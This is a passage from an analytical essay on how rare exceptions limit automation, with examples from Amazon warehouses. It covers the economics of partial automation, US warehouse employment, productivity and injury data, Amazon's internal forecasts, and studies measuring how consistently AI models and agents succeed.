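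The number of centres is only a rough measure of exceptions. Managers could close half-empty centres and send their work to others, so the number of centres may have fallen faster than the number of unreadable letters. People also wrote fewer letters by hand once they had email. Total mail volume fell by about a sixth between 1997 and 2013, but handwritten mail probably fell much more.

Addresses are also easier to learn from than warehouse goods. Software can check its reading against a list of real addresses and reject an impossible one. When a clerk types in an address the software couldn't read, the answer can label the picture, which provides a training example without extra work. A misread address may send a letter to the wrong town, but failing to read one does no damage, whereas a robot can break a product while learning to hold it.

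### How the rates compare

In the strict sense, rare exceptions set the pace of automation if the hard cases shrink at a slower proportional rate than the easy ones did as engineers automated them. Progress on the easy cases was also slow in picking from pods. People did all of this work in 2015. If a robot could complete 57 of every 100 requests by early 2025, the share left to people had fallen by about 8% a year.

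If failures now fall by a fifth every two years, roughly the time between the two Robin studies, they are declining by about 11% a year, faster than before. This comparison is fragile because it combines different robots and because the 57% depends on how many requests pass Vulcan's check, but the figures don't show the slowdown that the premise predicts.

Even a steady decline can leave people with work for a long time. If people's share of picks fell by 11% a year, it would take about 19 years to go from 43% to 5%. At the mail centres' rate of 19% a year, it would take about ten. Rising sales can also cancel out the gain. Amazon's unit sales grew by 17% in the second quarter of 2026, partly because its Prime Day sale fell in that quarter. If sales kept growing at that rate, an 11% annual fall in exceptions per item wouldn't reduce the total number of exceptions.

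The decline in failures could slow later as the mix of failures changes. About 65% of the picking arm's failures were missed picks. If those fell by 20% a year and the others stayed the same, total failures would fall by 13% in the first year but by only about 8% in the sixth, because missed picks would make up a smaller share of the remaining failures. Robots may well follow this pattern, since Wang and colleagues expected their model to prevent far more drops than multiple picks.

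Within a single building, redesign removes exceptions all at once rather than along such a curve. When a warehouse replaces its pods with open totes, the exceptions caused by bands and compartment lips disappear, however rare or varied they were. Across a company, those exceptions shrink only as fast as it converts its buildings. If it converts a twentieth of its buildings each year, the last pods will be gone after 20 years, about as long as learning would take at 11% a year.

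## When it pays to stop short of full automation

A company may leave some exceptions to people long after engineers know how to automate them. Once a machine fails in only a few cases, each further improvement may save less in wages than it costs.

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, model this decision as a choice of how accurate to make an AI system. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who studied Amazon's Robin arm.) They apply the model to computer vision, software that recognises what an image shows. Warehouses have plenty of visual tasks, such as checking returned goods for damage.

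### The rising cost of accuracy

In the model, a firm fine-tunes a general vision model, training it further on examples of the firm's own task. The system makes fewer mistakes with more images, more training steps or a larger model, but each addition helps less than the one before. Li and colleagues measured this for 80 combinations of those inputs and task difficulty, which ranged from distinguishing two kinds of object to distinguishing 500.

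In one set of estimates for a task with two possible answers, a small system saves 80% of the human work and a larger one saves 91%. The larger system needs four times as many images and 100 times as much computation to train, but it only roughly halves the work left to people, from 20% to 9%.

To convert accuracy into working time, Li and colleagues estimate how much uncertainty a person still has to resolve. A choice between two equally likely answers has an uncertainty of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and a choice among 500 has one of 6.2. The AI system removes some of this, and a person removes the rest, down to the level that a competent worker normally reaches. If U₀ is the uncertainty at the start, U₁ the uncertainty after the AI's answer and U₂ the acceptable level, then

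share of human work saved = (U₀ − U₁) / (U₀ − U₂)

Suppose a system reduces the uncertainty of a two-way choice from 0.69 to 0.20, and the acceptable level is 0.10. It removes 0.49 of the required 0.59, so it saves 83% of the work. If it reached 0.10 without help, it would save all the work, which is full automation.

The formula relies on experiments from the 1950s in which people's reaction times rose linearly with the uncertainty of a choice. That relationship is plausible for someone looking at a picture, but picking up a fallen parcel takes just as long however sure the machine is about what it is. The formula also assumes that a person can continue exactly where the AI stopped. In terms of H = qk + r, it ignores the extra time people need to make sense of a half-finished case and the time staff spend on routine checks.

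### A worked example

Suppose a firm is comparing the five-year costs of automating its checks on returned goods. Li and colleagues put engineering and maintenance at about $3.5 million for the five years, regardless of accuracy. The other figures here are invented. Data and computing add $0.1 million for a system that saves 80% of the work, $0.4 million for 90%, $1.5 million for 98% and $6 million for 100%. The four columns on the right give the cost of the system plus the remaining wages, in millions of dollars, for different original wage bills.

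| Work saved | System cost | One firm, $2m in wages | One firm, $5m | Ten firms sharing, $50m | 100 firms sharing, $500m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 50.0 | 500.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 13.6 | 103.6 |
| 90% | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 8.9 | 53.9 |
| 98% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 15.0 |
| 100% | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The small firm should automate nothing, because engineering alone costs more than its wage bill. The firm that pays $5 million in wages should stop at 90%. Going from 98% to 100% would cost it another $4.5 million and save only $0.1 million in wages. If ten such firms share one system, they should automate 98% of the work. If a hundred firms share it, the last 2% of the work costs $10 million in wages, so full automation is cheapest.

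The technology is the same in every column. Only the amount of work over which the firms can spread its cost differs.

### What the model finds for American firms

Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations, taken from the US Labor Department's catalogue of jobs. In 2023 they asked 3,778 people who knew these occupations how often workers make mistakes, and used the answers to set the accuracy an AI system would have to match. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to estimate how many separate judgements each task involves and how many possible answers each judgement has, and five researchers checked the estimates.

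If every firm has to build its own systems, automation is worthwhile for 10.8% of the pay that goes to this visual work. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of that and full automation for 2.4. More than 99.99% of firms automate nothing, so nearly all the savings come from a small number of very large companies.

If all the firms in an industry group can use the same system, the share worth automating rises to 96.7%. If every firm in the economy can use it, the share reaches 99.6%, and full automation makes up 95.8 percentage points of that.

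These figures undercut the paper's conclusion that partial automation is often the rational long-run outcome. Martin Fleming, a co-author, told a 2026 conference that partial automation is "pervasive" and that full automation suits relatively few tasks, according to Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*. His description fits the results for firms acting alone. Li and colleagues call economy-wide sharing an upper limit, but they consider sharing within an industry realistic in the near term. At that scale, even the partial systems do 93% of the visual work on average.

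Partial automation remains mainly in tasks with many possible answers. When the model allows sharing within an industry, it fully automates nearly all the visual work of airport security screeners, who mostly sort images into a few categories. It fully automates none of the visual work of zoologists, who may have to tell about 260 kinds of animal apart.

Even the screeners would keep most of their work, since the automated part takes up only 24% of their time. Across the economy, the visual tasks worth automating account for less than 4% of all pay. "Full" automation here means automating all of the visual part of one task, and people may still do everything else.

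The 11% figure is a poor guide to a company like Amazon, which is large enough to spread development costs almost as an industry would. A small warehouse can get some of the same benefit by buying from a supplier that serves many customers, such as Plus One Robotics. However, customers can share only the software. Each site still needs its own arms, cameras, floor space and technicians, and the model includes none of these. Sharing should therefore do less to move robotic picking towards full automation than it does for image reading.

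### Which cases to leave to people

In Li and colleagues' model, a person can finish a case that the AI has partly solved. Warehouses more often let the machine finish most cases alone and give the rest to people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) compares both kinds of arrangement in a fact-checking experiment.

About 1,500 Americans each judged 30 statements as true or false, with GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true shown beside it. They were right 73.5% of the time, and would have been right 73.3% of the time if they had copied the AI. But they did better than the AI when it put the probability at 50%, getting 62% of those statements right. When its estimate was close to 0% or 100%, they would have done better to follow it. They tended to overrule it because they trusted their own information too much.

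Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best policy was to accept the AI's answer whenever its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and to send the rest of the cases to people. They predicted that this policy would be 75.1% accurate. In a second experiment they tested it and four others, and all five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain cases added almost nothing, so the benefit came from sorting the cases well.

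In the first experiment, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure. Li and colleagues' formula implies that they should have needed no time when the AI was certain. This result is evidence against the idea that people can finish a half-solved case in proportionally less time.

The policy also leaves out wages. A participant took about 47 seconds per statement, which would cost 29 cents at the $22 an hour that Amazon's warehouse staff earn on average. Spending that raises the chance of a right answer by 12 percentage points on the most uncertain statements, so a firm should pay for it only if each additional right answer is worth at least about $2.40.

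Better AI soon weakened the case for keeping people involved. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model two years newer. The best policy would still send a substantial share of statements to people, though far fewer than with GPT-4o, but would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. Full automation would probably be the better choice once wages are included.

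That estimate assumes people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. It also concerns a task in which people contribute only information. If a robot can't reach an item behind a box, identifying the item with more certainty doesn't help.

### How automation can make the remaining work more valuable

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models the value of a worker's output as the quality of every task multiplied together, so one badly done task lowers the value of the rest. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, automating one task can change the value of the others, so a firm can't simply add up the savings from each task.

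Suppose a worker divides the day equally among four tasks. The quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and the value of the output is proportional to the product of the four qualities. If a machine takes over two tasks, the worker can spend twice as long on each of the other two, which doubles their quality. The value of the output then quadruples if the machine does its tasks as well as the worker did. If the machine is only half as good at each, the value stays the same (½ × ½ × 2 × 2 = 1). Any machine better than that raises the value of the output and may also raise the worker's pay.

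Leaving some tasks to workers works only if extra time helps them do those tasks better. A technician who no longer has to do routine inspections might diagnose a difficult fault more accurately. But a picker who spends twice as long taking a bottle of shampoo out of a pod doesn't do it twice as well. When drive robots removed the walking, Amazon's pickers handled more items rather than spending longer on each one.

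Higher output per worker can also reduce the number of workers a firm needs. Alex Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that the effect depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. The firm may hire if they buy much more, but it needs fewer people if they buy about the same amount as before.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply a related idea to the whole economy. They treat tasks as "weak links", meaning that more of one task only partly makes up for a shortage of another. In a simple case with two tasks, total output Y depends on the amounts Y₁ and Y₂ as follows:

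1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂

If people produce 10 units of the first task and machines produce 10 of the second, output is 5. If the machines improve tenfold, output rises to only 9.1, and even unlimited machine work couldn't raise it above 10. After the tenfold improvement, one more unit of human work adds more than three-quarters of a unit to output, up from about a quarter. People's work has become more valuable, even though they are no better at their task, because it is now the main limit on output.

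Jones and Tonetti simulate the American economy on this basis. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but only around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. These figures are preliminary and depend on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks firms automated in the past. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to the weight economists give to such bottlenecks.

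A valuable task doesn't necessarily bring high pay. The jam breaker at PIT9 could restart a whole line but earned only about the average warehouse wage, because almost anyone could learn the job. Krass summarises research by David Autor and Neil Thompson that supports this. They compared two jobs in which computers took over the routine parts. Accounting clerks kept the problem-solving, and their wages rose while their numbers fell. Inventory clerks kept simpler work such as counting and weighing stock, and their wages fell while their numbers rose.

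### How long partial automation lasts

Growiec (2021) notes in *Automation, Partial and Full* that demand for human work rises when machines take over some steps of a complex task and falls when they take over all of them. How long people benefit from partial automation therefore depends on what keeps the last steps from being automated.

Falling computing prices make full automation more affordable, but slowly for a firm acting alone. Li and colleagues assume that the price of computing falls by about 18% a year. If computing made up the whole $4.5 million needed to go from 98% to 100% in the worked example, the firm with $5 million in wages would have to wait about 19 years for that step to pay for itself. Ten firms sharing the system would wait less than eight years.

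The $3.5 million engineering cost doesn't fall when chips get cheaper. Li and colleagues based it on an IBM forecasting project and adjusted it for wage growth since 2018. If AI tools do more of the programming, this cost could fall a good deal, and many firms that now automate nothing would start automating.

Large general models could remove the barrier faster. Li and colleagues studied small models that a firm fine-tunes for one task, and they acknowledge that a much larger model would fully automate tasks of reasonable complexity. A supplier that has already trained such a model for other customers can charge each new customer mainly for use. The supplier bears the high cost of accuracy and can spread it over millions of users.

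There is also reason to expect that people will keep doing a small, slowly shrinking share of the work. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), Farboodi, Koh and Xia model an economy in which machines learn from data that production generates. In the model, the share of tasks done by people eventually falls as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the last. If the share were 10% after ten years and fell in inverse proportion to time, it would be 5% after 20 years and 2.5% after 40. The strict claim about exceptions requires this proportional slowdown.

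In this model the slowdown comes from prices. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but firms get more value from using their computing power elsewhere. Farboodi and colleagues derive the result for a fixed stock of machines and computers, so it probably understates how fast the decline will be. They also show that if data from each task helps with others, directly or through a chain of related tasks, people's share eventually shrinks to nothing. In a warehouse, for example, records of picking might help train a stowing robot.

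Firms can also make the task easier instead of making the machine more accurate. Li and colleagues estimate that a small system saves 80% of the work on a two-way choice but only 35% when there are 500 possible answers. A warehouse could more than double the saving with a system of the same size if it turned a 500-way choice into a yes-or-no check, perhaps by having suppliers put barcodes where a camera can see them. Replacing pods with open totes similarly makes grasping easier.

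Redesigning jobs can cut employment even if the task stays only partly automated. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, points out that firms redraw jobs after automating parts of them. Suppose robots take over 90% of the picking at ten stations. The warehouse can send all the difficult items to one manual station instead of keeping a person at each of the ten. If those items take no longer than average to pick, one person can handle them.

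The last part of a job can also be the most profitable to automate. Imas compares spending $10 million to automate one of a job's 20 remaining tasks with spending it to automate the only task left. Only the second lets the firm save the worker's whole wage. Imas therefore thinks warehouse jobs, which consist of few tasks, are at greater risk than office jobs that combine many.

Li and colleagues' model has no such jump because it counts savings in fractions of a worker. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* gives another reason to expect a jump. In that 2026 paper, improvements in AI bring gains only once it can carry out a longer run of consecutive steps. If a person works between two machines, automating the person's step also removes the handover on each side.

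A similar jump would occur at a small site that pays a full-time attendant who is needed for only one minute an hour. Partial automation could last there for years, until a single upgrade makes the attendant unnecessary.

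## What happened to warehouse jobs

Robots can affect warehouse workers in four ways. A company may lay people off or create fewer jobs than it otherwise would have. It may also change people's tasks or their working conditions, such as the pace and the risk of injury, while employing as many people as before.

Avoided hiring is the hardest of these to measure, because no existing worker loses a job. Any estimate depends on a guess about how many people the company would have employed without the robots.

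### Employment in US warehouses

The US warehousing and storage industry had 1,839,200 jobs in October 2026, 700 fewer than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly jobs report, *The Employment Situation* (2026). FRED's *All Employees, Warehousing and Storage* (2026) shows that employment varied by no more than 1,200 jobs from July to October.

Warehouse employment changed much more in the years before. FreightWaves' *Monthly trucking employment report* gives 1,342,000 warehouse jobs in March 2020, as the pandemic began, and a peak of 1,960,300 in June 2022. BLS has since revised these figures, but they imply a loss of about 120,000 jobs, or 6%, since the peak.

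Robots probably had little to do with most of that loss. About 99,000 of the jobs had gone by November 2023, almost a year before Amazon opened its Shreveport centre or began testing Vulcan's picking arm. FreightWaves attributes the decline to the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Since November 2023, jobs have disappeared more slowly, even as Amazon's robots have become more capable. If the new robots were already displacing workers on a national scale, the losses would more likely have sped up.

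These figures include jobs at Amazon's fulfilment centres. Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) explains that the statistics classify a job by the main activity at its location, so these jobs count as warehousing, not retail. Agency workers at a warehouse count as temporary help instead. A company that replaces its own staff with agency workers therefore seems to cut warehouse jobs even if the same number of people work in the building.

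The industry also grew from 23,190 private sites in the second quarter of 2025 to 23,848 in the first quarter of 2026, an increase of nearly 3%, according to BLS's *Warehousing and Storage*. The average site has about 77 employees, far fewer than a large Amazon centre, so most warehouses are too small to spread the cost of robots as Amazon can.

### Output per hour

If robots save labour, an industry that uses more of them should produce more per hour of work. BLS's *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026) shows that US warehousing did the reverse for several years:

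| Change | 2019–2025, average per year | 2025 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +2.5% | +1.8% |
| Hours worked | +6.8% | +0.4% |
| Output per hour | −4.1% | +1.4% |
| Pay and benefits per hour | +4.8% | +2.0% |

Over the six years, output rose by about 16% and hours by about 48%, so output per hour fell by more than a fifth. The decline began earlier, since output per hour in FRED's *Labor Productivity for Transportation and Warehousing* (2026) doubles between 1992 and 2014 and then falls back to its 1992 level by 2024. BLS's August 2026 revision made the recent fall much smaller, but productivity still ended 2025 only about 14% above its 1992 level.

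Robots are unlikely to have made warehouse workers less productive, and there are better explanations for the fall in measured productivity. BLS usually measures an industry's output by its sales, adjusted for prices, not by the number of items people handle. A warehouse that used to send full pallets to shops and now sends single items to homes needs far more handling for the same goods. If prices and the price index don't fully reflect the extra handling, output per hour falls. BLS also lists contract workers and unused capacity among the influences on productivity. If a company replaces agency workers with its own staff, the industry's hours rise even if the amount of work stays the same.

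Whatever labour robots saved nationally between 2019 and 2025 was too little to outweigh everything else that affected warehouse employment. These figures can't show what robots did in any one building.

The 2025 gain is closer to what automation should produce. If output per hour rises by 1.4% a year and output stays the same, the industry needs about 26,000 fewer people each year. But output rose by 1.8%, so hours went up slightly.

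### Amazon's headcount and the size of its sites

Amazon's total worldwide workforce has changed little. Fortune put it at more than 1.5 million in October 2024, and the company's 2025 annual report gave the same figure, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026).

Its sales have grown much faster. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, units sold rose 11% while staff rose less than 2%, so the number of employees per unit fell by at least 8%. That is a large change for one year, but it only roughly measures the labour saved in warehouses, partly because some of the units may come from sellers who store and ship their own goods.

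The average number of workers per site is less helpful, because Amazon's network now includes many small buildings. Suppose a company has ten fulfilment centres with 2,500 people each and opens ten delivery stations (local depots where drivers collect parcels) with 150 each. Its average falls from 2,500 to 1,325, even though no centre has lost a worker. A falling average shows a saving in labour only if the sites are of the same type and handle similar volumes.

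Ideally, researchers would follow similar buildings for several years, some that get robots and some that don't, and compare the hours people work per item. Comparing whole firms can give the wrong answer, because a firm that cuts its costs with robots may win customers from its rivals and hire more people while the rivals lay people off. Robots then seem to create jobs, even if the industry as a whole loses them. Amazon's planners have compared one building with and without automation, but the version without it was hypothetical.

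### What the internal documents forecast

In October 2025 the New York Times reported on documents from Amazon's automation team. According to Gizmodo's *Leaked Amazon Plans Say Robots Will Help It Avoid Hiring 600,000 Workers*, the team expected robots to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, which would save about 30 cents on every item Amazon packs and delivers. At the company's average warehouse wage of $22 an hour, 30 cents pays for about 49 seconds of work.

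Executives had also told Amazon's board in 2024 that automation could keep US headcount level while sales doubled by 2033, which would avoid more than 600,000 hires. The team's ultimate goal was to automate 75% of the company's operations.

The number of people a warehouse needs is proportional to the number of items multiplied by the human time per item. For headcount to stay level as forecast, the time per item has to halve if the number of items doubles. Doubling in the nine years from 2024 to 2033 requires growth of 8% a year, so human time per item has to fall by a little over 7% a year. Amazon's employees per unit fell by slightly more than that in the year to the third quarter of 2025.

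The result depends heavily on sales. The table shows what happens if human time per item halves over those nine years in every case:

| Growth in items per year | Items after nine years | Staff after nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.4 times as many | 29% fewer |
| 8% | twice as many | no change |
| 11% | 2.6 times as many | 28% more |

The robots and their exceptions are the same in all three rows, but Amazon would reduce its workforce in one, keep it the same size in another and hire hundreds of thousands of people in the last.

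The documents' figures also imply that robots would be only part of the reason headcount stayed level. Amazon employs about 1.2 million people in the United States. If its staff doubled along with sales, it would need another 1.2 million, but the documents' figure is a little over 600,000. Perhaps the planners assumed that many jobs, such as those in offices, don't grow in line with sales, or that other improvements would also save labour. If so, staff per unit sold would fall by a quarter without the new automation and by half with it.

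The 75% goal is harder to interpret, since it could refer to 75% of tasks, items or working hours. If Amazon removed 75% of the human hours per item and doubled its sales, it would need half its current staff. But the board heard a forecast that staffing would stay level. Either the company expected to reach the goal only after 2033, or automating 75% of operations would leave people with well over 25% of the work.

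### Shreveport and its copies

Shreveport, with about a thousand robots, needed roughly 25% fewer people than it would have without automation, according to estimates in the documents. H, the share of human work that remains, is therefore about 75% for the whole building. That is a modest reduction for Amazon's most advanced warehouse, which is consistent with people there still unpacking arriving goods and putting them into bins.

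Amazon planned to use the same design at about 40 sites by the end of 2027. If each site employed 2,500 people, as Shreveport is due to at full scale, and that was 25% fewer than it would otherwise need, the 40 sites would avoid about 33,000 hires. That is about a fifth of the 160,000 in the forecast, so most of the avoided hires would have to come from other buildings or other changes.

Jobs avoided through automation are hard to see when a new warehouse still adds jobs. The first copy of Amazon's Shreveport warehouse opened in Virginia Beach in April 2025. When Amazon announced it in 2023, the state's governor said that it and a delivery station would bring about 1,000 full-time jobs. If automation reduced staffing at both buildings by the same share as at Shreveport, the two would have needed about 330 more workers with less automation. The city still gained about 1,000 jobs, and nobody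 there was laid off.

The documents show that Amazon, aware of how this might look, considered taking part in more parades and toy drives and using terms such as "advanced technology" instead of "automation" and "AI". Amazon told the Times that it doesn't ask employees to avoid any terms and that its community events are unrelated to its automation plans.

Amazon's main reply was that the documents gave an incomplete picture. Kelly Nantel, a spokesperson, said they seemed to reflect one team's perspective and not the company's hiring strategy. She also said Amazon planned to hire 250,000 people for the 2025 holiday season. Udit Madan, who runs Amazon's worldwide operations, said the company has used savings from automation to create other jobs, for example at new delivery hubs in rural areas.

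Nantel's point about one team is reasonable, because an automation team has a motive to promise large savings. Holiday hiring doesn't contradict the forecast, because a company can take on 250,000 people for a few weeks and still create fewer permanent jobs than it used to. Madan's reply is stronger because new delivery hubs do need permanent staff, but he didn't say how many of the avoided jobs they would replace.

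Amazon planned to add many robotic arms in 2026, but since October 2025 it has dropped Blue Jay and has been installing Vulcan slowly. National warehouse employment stayed flat for the year. This could be because Amazon and others were avoiding hires, or because Amazon kept hiring while other warehouses shrank, so the flat total only weakly supports the forecast.

### Project Tetromino

Automation has barely reached the last stage of Amazon's network. At its delivery stations, people often sort parcels by hand, put them into bags and set them out for drivers, according to GeekWire. In August 2026, Business Insider reported on an internal plan, Project Tetromino, to build "fully automated" stations.

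Shopifreaks' *Amazon is developing fully automated last-mile delivery stations* (2026) gives the figures from that report. Amazon would spend $103 million on a pilot in 2028, build five more stations in 2029 for about $85 million each, and add ten in 2030. The stations would process packages about 2.5 times as fast as Amazon's current design. Some of the technology could come from Boxbot, a Californian start-up whose conveyors and storage trays put parcels in order for loading into a van.

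Amazon spokesman Brad Glasser called the report's details "inaccurate" and said they don't reflect the company's current plans. He described the project as one of many early ideas that change a good deal as Amazon tests them. The dates and costs are therefore best read as one version of a proposal.

Even in that version, Amazon would have only 16 such stations by the end of 2030. At $22 an hour, a station would have to replace about 190 full-time workers for ten years to cover its $85 million cost, ignoring benefits, interest and repairs. The real number is probably lower, because Amazon would otherwise have to pay for ordinary stations, and one fast station might replace two of them.

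People still do most of the work at Amazon's delivery stations, but exceptions aren't the reason, because Amazon hasn't yet installed machines there whose failures people would have to deal with. Most of the parcels are sealed and labelled, so they should be easier for machines to handle than the loose goods in a pod. Boxbot's chief executive, Austin Oehlerking, says companies have mostly designed automated storage for fulfilment centres, and that his firm is filling a gap.

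### How the tasks changed

Robots have changed workers' tasks much more visibly than the number of jobs in the warehouses that use them. Stenlund reports that staff at Amazon's Tracy centre, for example, now do more monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting. According to WHYY, the Wilmington centre was preparing in September 2026 to have robots take containers of parcels to the dock. Workers would no longer have to walk and push the containers, but they would still load the trucks.

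Official statistics mostly don't show such changes because job titles stay the same. Workers who walk the aisles and workers who stand at a picking station both count as order fillers. In 2025, US warehouses employed about 458,000 stock clerks and order fillers and 433,000 people who move goods by hand, together nearly half of their workforce.

### Injuries

The best evidence on working conditions comes from Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*. They found 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones at robotic warehouses than at traditional ones. George Mason University, Greenwood's employer, explains the study's categories in *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*. Severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, cause people to miss work. Non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often lead to lighter duties but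 no absence.

The proposed explanation is that robots remove the most dangerous tasks and make the remaining ones faster and more repetitive. Pickers at traditional centres walk between picks, which rests their arms and varies their movement, while those at robotic centres stand still as one pod after another arrives. Burtch and colleagues also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Those at robotic sites called the work less exhausting, but some said managers expected them to pick two to three times as fast as workers elsewhere. Some felt burnt out, and others said they "zone out".

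The study compares different sites, so the robots may not be responsible for the whole difference. Amazon decides which buildings get them, and those buildings may also be newer, larger or busier. The timing of the injuries supports the explanation about pace. Non-severe injuries rose especially sharply around Prime Day and the winter holidays, when the buildings were the same but the work was faster. But peak periods also bring longer shifts and inexperienced temporary staff, so pace is unlikely to be the only cause. Burtch and colleagues attribute the rise only partly to pace.

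Some of the change could also come from how injuries are classified. If a robotic centre has more light work, an injured worker may do that instead of staying at home, and a sprain that would have counted as severe then counts as non-severe.

National injury rates for 2024 give a sense of scale. For every 100 full-time warehouse workers, BLS recorded 1.5 injuries or illnesses that led to days away from work, and 2.6 that led only to a transfer or restricted duties. If a traditional centre had these rates, the study's percentages would give a robotic one the following:

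| Cases per 100 full-time workers | Traditional centre | Robotic centre |
|---|---|---|
| Days away from work | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Transfer or restricted duties only | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Total | 4.1 | 5.5 |

In this example, the robotic centre has a third more injuries overall but 40% fewer severe ones. Reclassifying severe injuries as milder ones can't account for all of the change, because milder injuries rise by 2.0 and severe ones fall by only 0.6.

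This may explain why Amazon and its critics can both cite evidence, since a count of all injuries can favour the critics' view while a count of severe ones favours Amazon's. Amazon says robots make work safer because they lift heavy goods and reach high shelves. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, reported in 2021 and 2022 that injury rates were higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its others, according to 凤凰网. The coalition used injury records for 2017 to 2020 that Amazon had filed with the US government.

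The coalition had also surveyed nearly 1,000 Amazon workers online. They said robots had sped up the work and made injuries more likely. People with complaints may have been more likely to answer, but their account agrees with the posts that Burtch and colleagues studied. A 2024 Senate report called Amazon's warehouses "uniquely dangerous", which the company rejects, according to the trade publication Retail Dive. That description covers Amazon as a whole, so it doesn't show whether robots caused the danger.

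The extra injuries mostly affect people who handle ordinary cases at a pace the robots make possible, and have little to do with exceptions. If robotic arms took over the picking, workers would no longer have to make these repetitive movements. The people left to handle exceptions would face different risks, from tasks such as lifting fallen goods or clearing a jammed belt.

### Why so few jobs have gone

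Sales growth is the main reason Amazon's headcount hasn't fallen. If employees per unit had fallen by 8% and sales hadn't grown, the company would have needed over 100,000 fewer people within a year. Sales growth of 11% slightly more than offset that reduction.

Growth is a weaker explanation for the industry as a whole. Measured output rose by only 16% between 2019 and 2025, while hours rose by 48%. Most of the extra hours therefore came from using more labor per unit of output, probably because online shoppers order single items. Exceptions could have caused this only if automation had added more work than it removed in a large part of the industry, and nothing in the figures suggests that it did.

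Sales growth also can't explain why human time per item falls so slowly. A decline of 8% a year is fast for most industries, but slow for a company with a million robots. Part of the reason is that construction is slow and expensive. Amazon planned to take until the end of 2027 to bring the Shreveport design to about 40 sites, and that design saves only a quarter of the labour.

Rising labour costs gave US warehouses good reason to automate after 2019. Pay and benefits per hour rose by 4.8% a year, and labour costs per unit of output rose by 9.3% a year. A plentiful supply of cheap workers could also slow automation, because companies can fill jobs easily and robots save less money, but that doesn't fit those years. The pressure has since eased, with labour costs per unit up by just 0.6% in 2025. Hiring has also weakened across the economy. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, and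 hiring was flat in every major industry, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026).

Some warehouse workers are employed directly to handle exceptions. If Amazon's current robots never failed, the company would need fewer floor monitors, jam breakers and repair technicians. It would still need people to pick from most of its pods, pack orders, load trucks and sort parcels at delivery stations. Those jobs are far more numerous, so the failures of existing robots explain only a small part of current employment.

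The indirect effect of exceptions is probably larger. A company may decide not to install a robot that would need too much help, and people then keep the whole task. This could well have happened with picking from pods, where Vulcan's arm would have left about 43 of every 100 requests to people. Those pickers would appear in the statistics as ordinary manual workers, even though they kept the work because of the robot's exceptions. How many jobs survive for this reason depends on whether Amazon would install a more reliable arm. It wouldn't if the arm were still too slow or too expensive, or if it didn't fit into older buildings.

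## Whether AI agents face the same obstacle

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step work with software tools. When a customer complains about a missing parcel, for example, an agent can look up the order, apply the company's rules and issue a refund. It has no gripper, so most of the failures that create exceptions in a warehouse can't happen to it. But the argument about exceptions applies to any machine that leaves some cases to people, if those cases take longer than ordinary ones, people have to stay available, and the number of leftover cases falls slowly.

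### Right once and right every time

Most tests of AI models count how often a model succeeds on a single try. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how likely models are to succeed every time. They wrote 136 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and made three variants of each by changing details such as names or layout. Eighteen models answered each of the 544 questions six times, without tools. Kelly and colleagues used these answers to calculate the chance that a model would get all four versions of a question right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

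The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they answered only 86% of the questions correctly 16 times in a row. Small differences between models also grew when they had to be right every time. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29 points behind on the stricter measure.

If a model had the same 97% chance of answering each question correctly, it would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because the errors cluster on a few questions. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right. Because errors cluster, a company can learn which cases its agent gets wrong and send them to people from the start.

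These rates overstate how often models fail in everyday work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, but much office work involves only text.

People aren't perfectly consistent either. Four people had answered each of the original questions, and all four were right on only 63% of them, even though the selection favoured questions that people found easy. GPT-6.2 Astra would be right four times out of four on 97.5% of questions. The people had no calculators or other aids, and four people answering once each isn't the same as one person answering four times. Still, an employer deciding whether to replace a clerk should compare the agent's error rate with the clerk's.

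The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time can be much wider in work with many steps. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that a computer-operating agent running on GPT-5, a model now several versions old, completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten.

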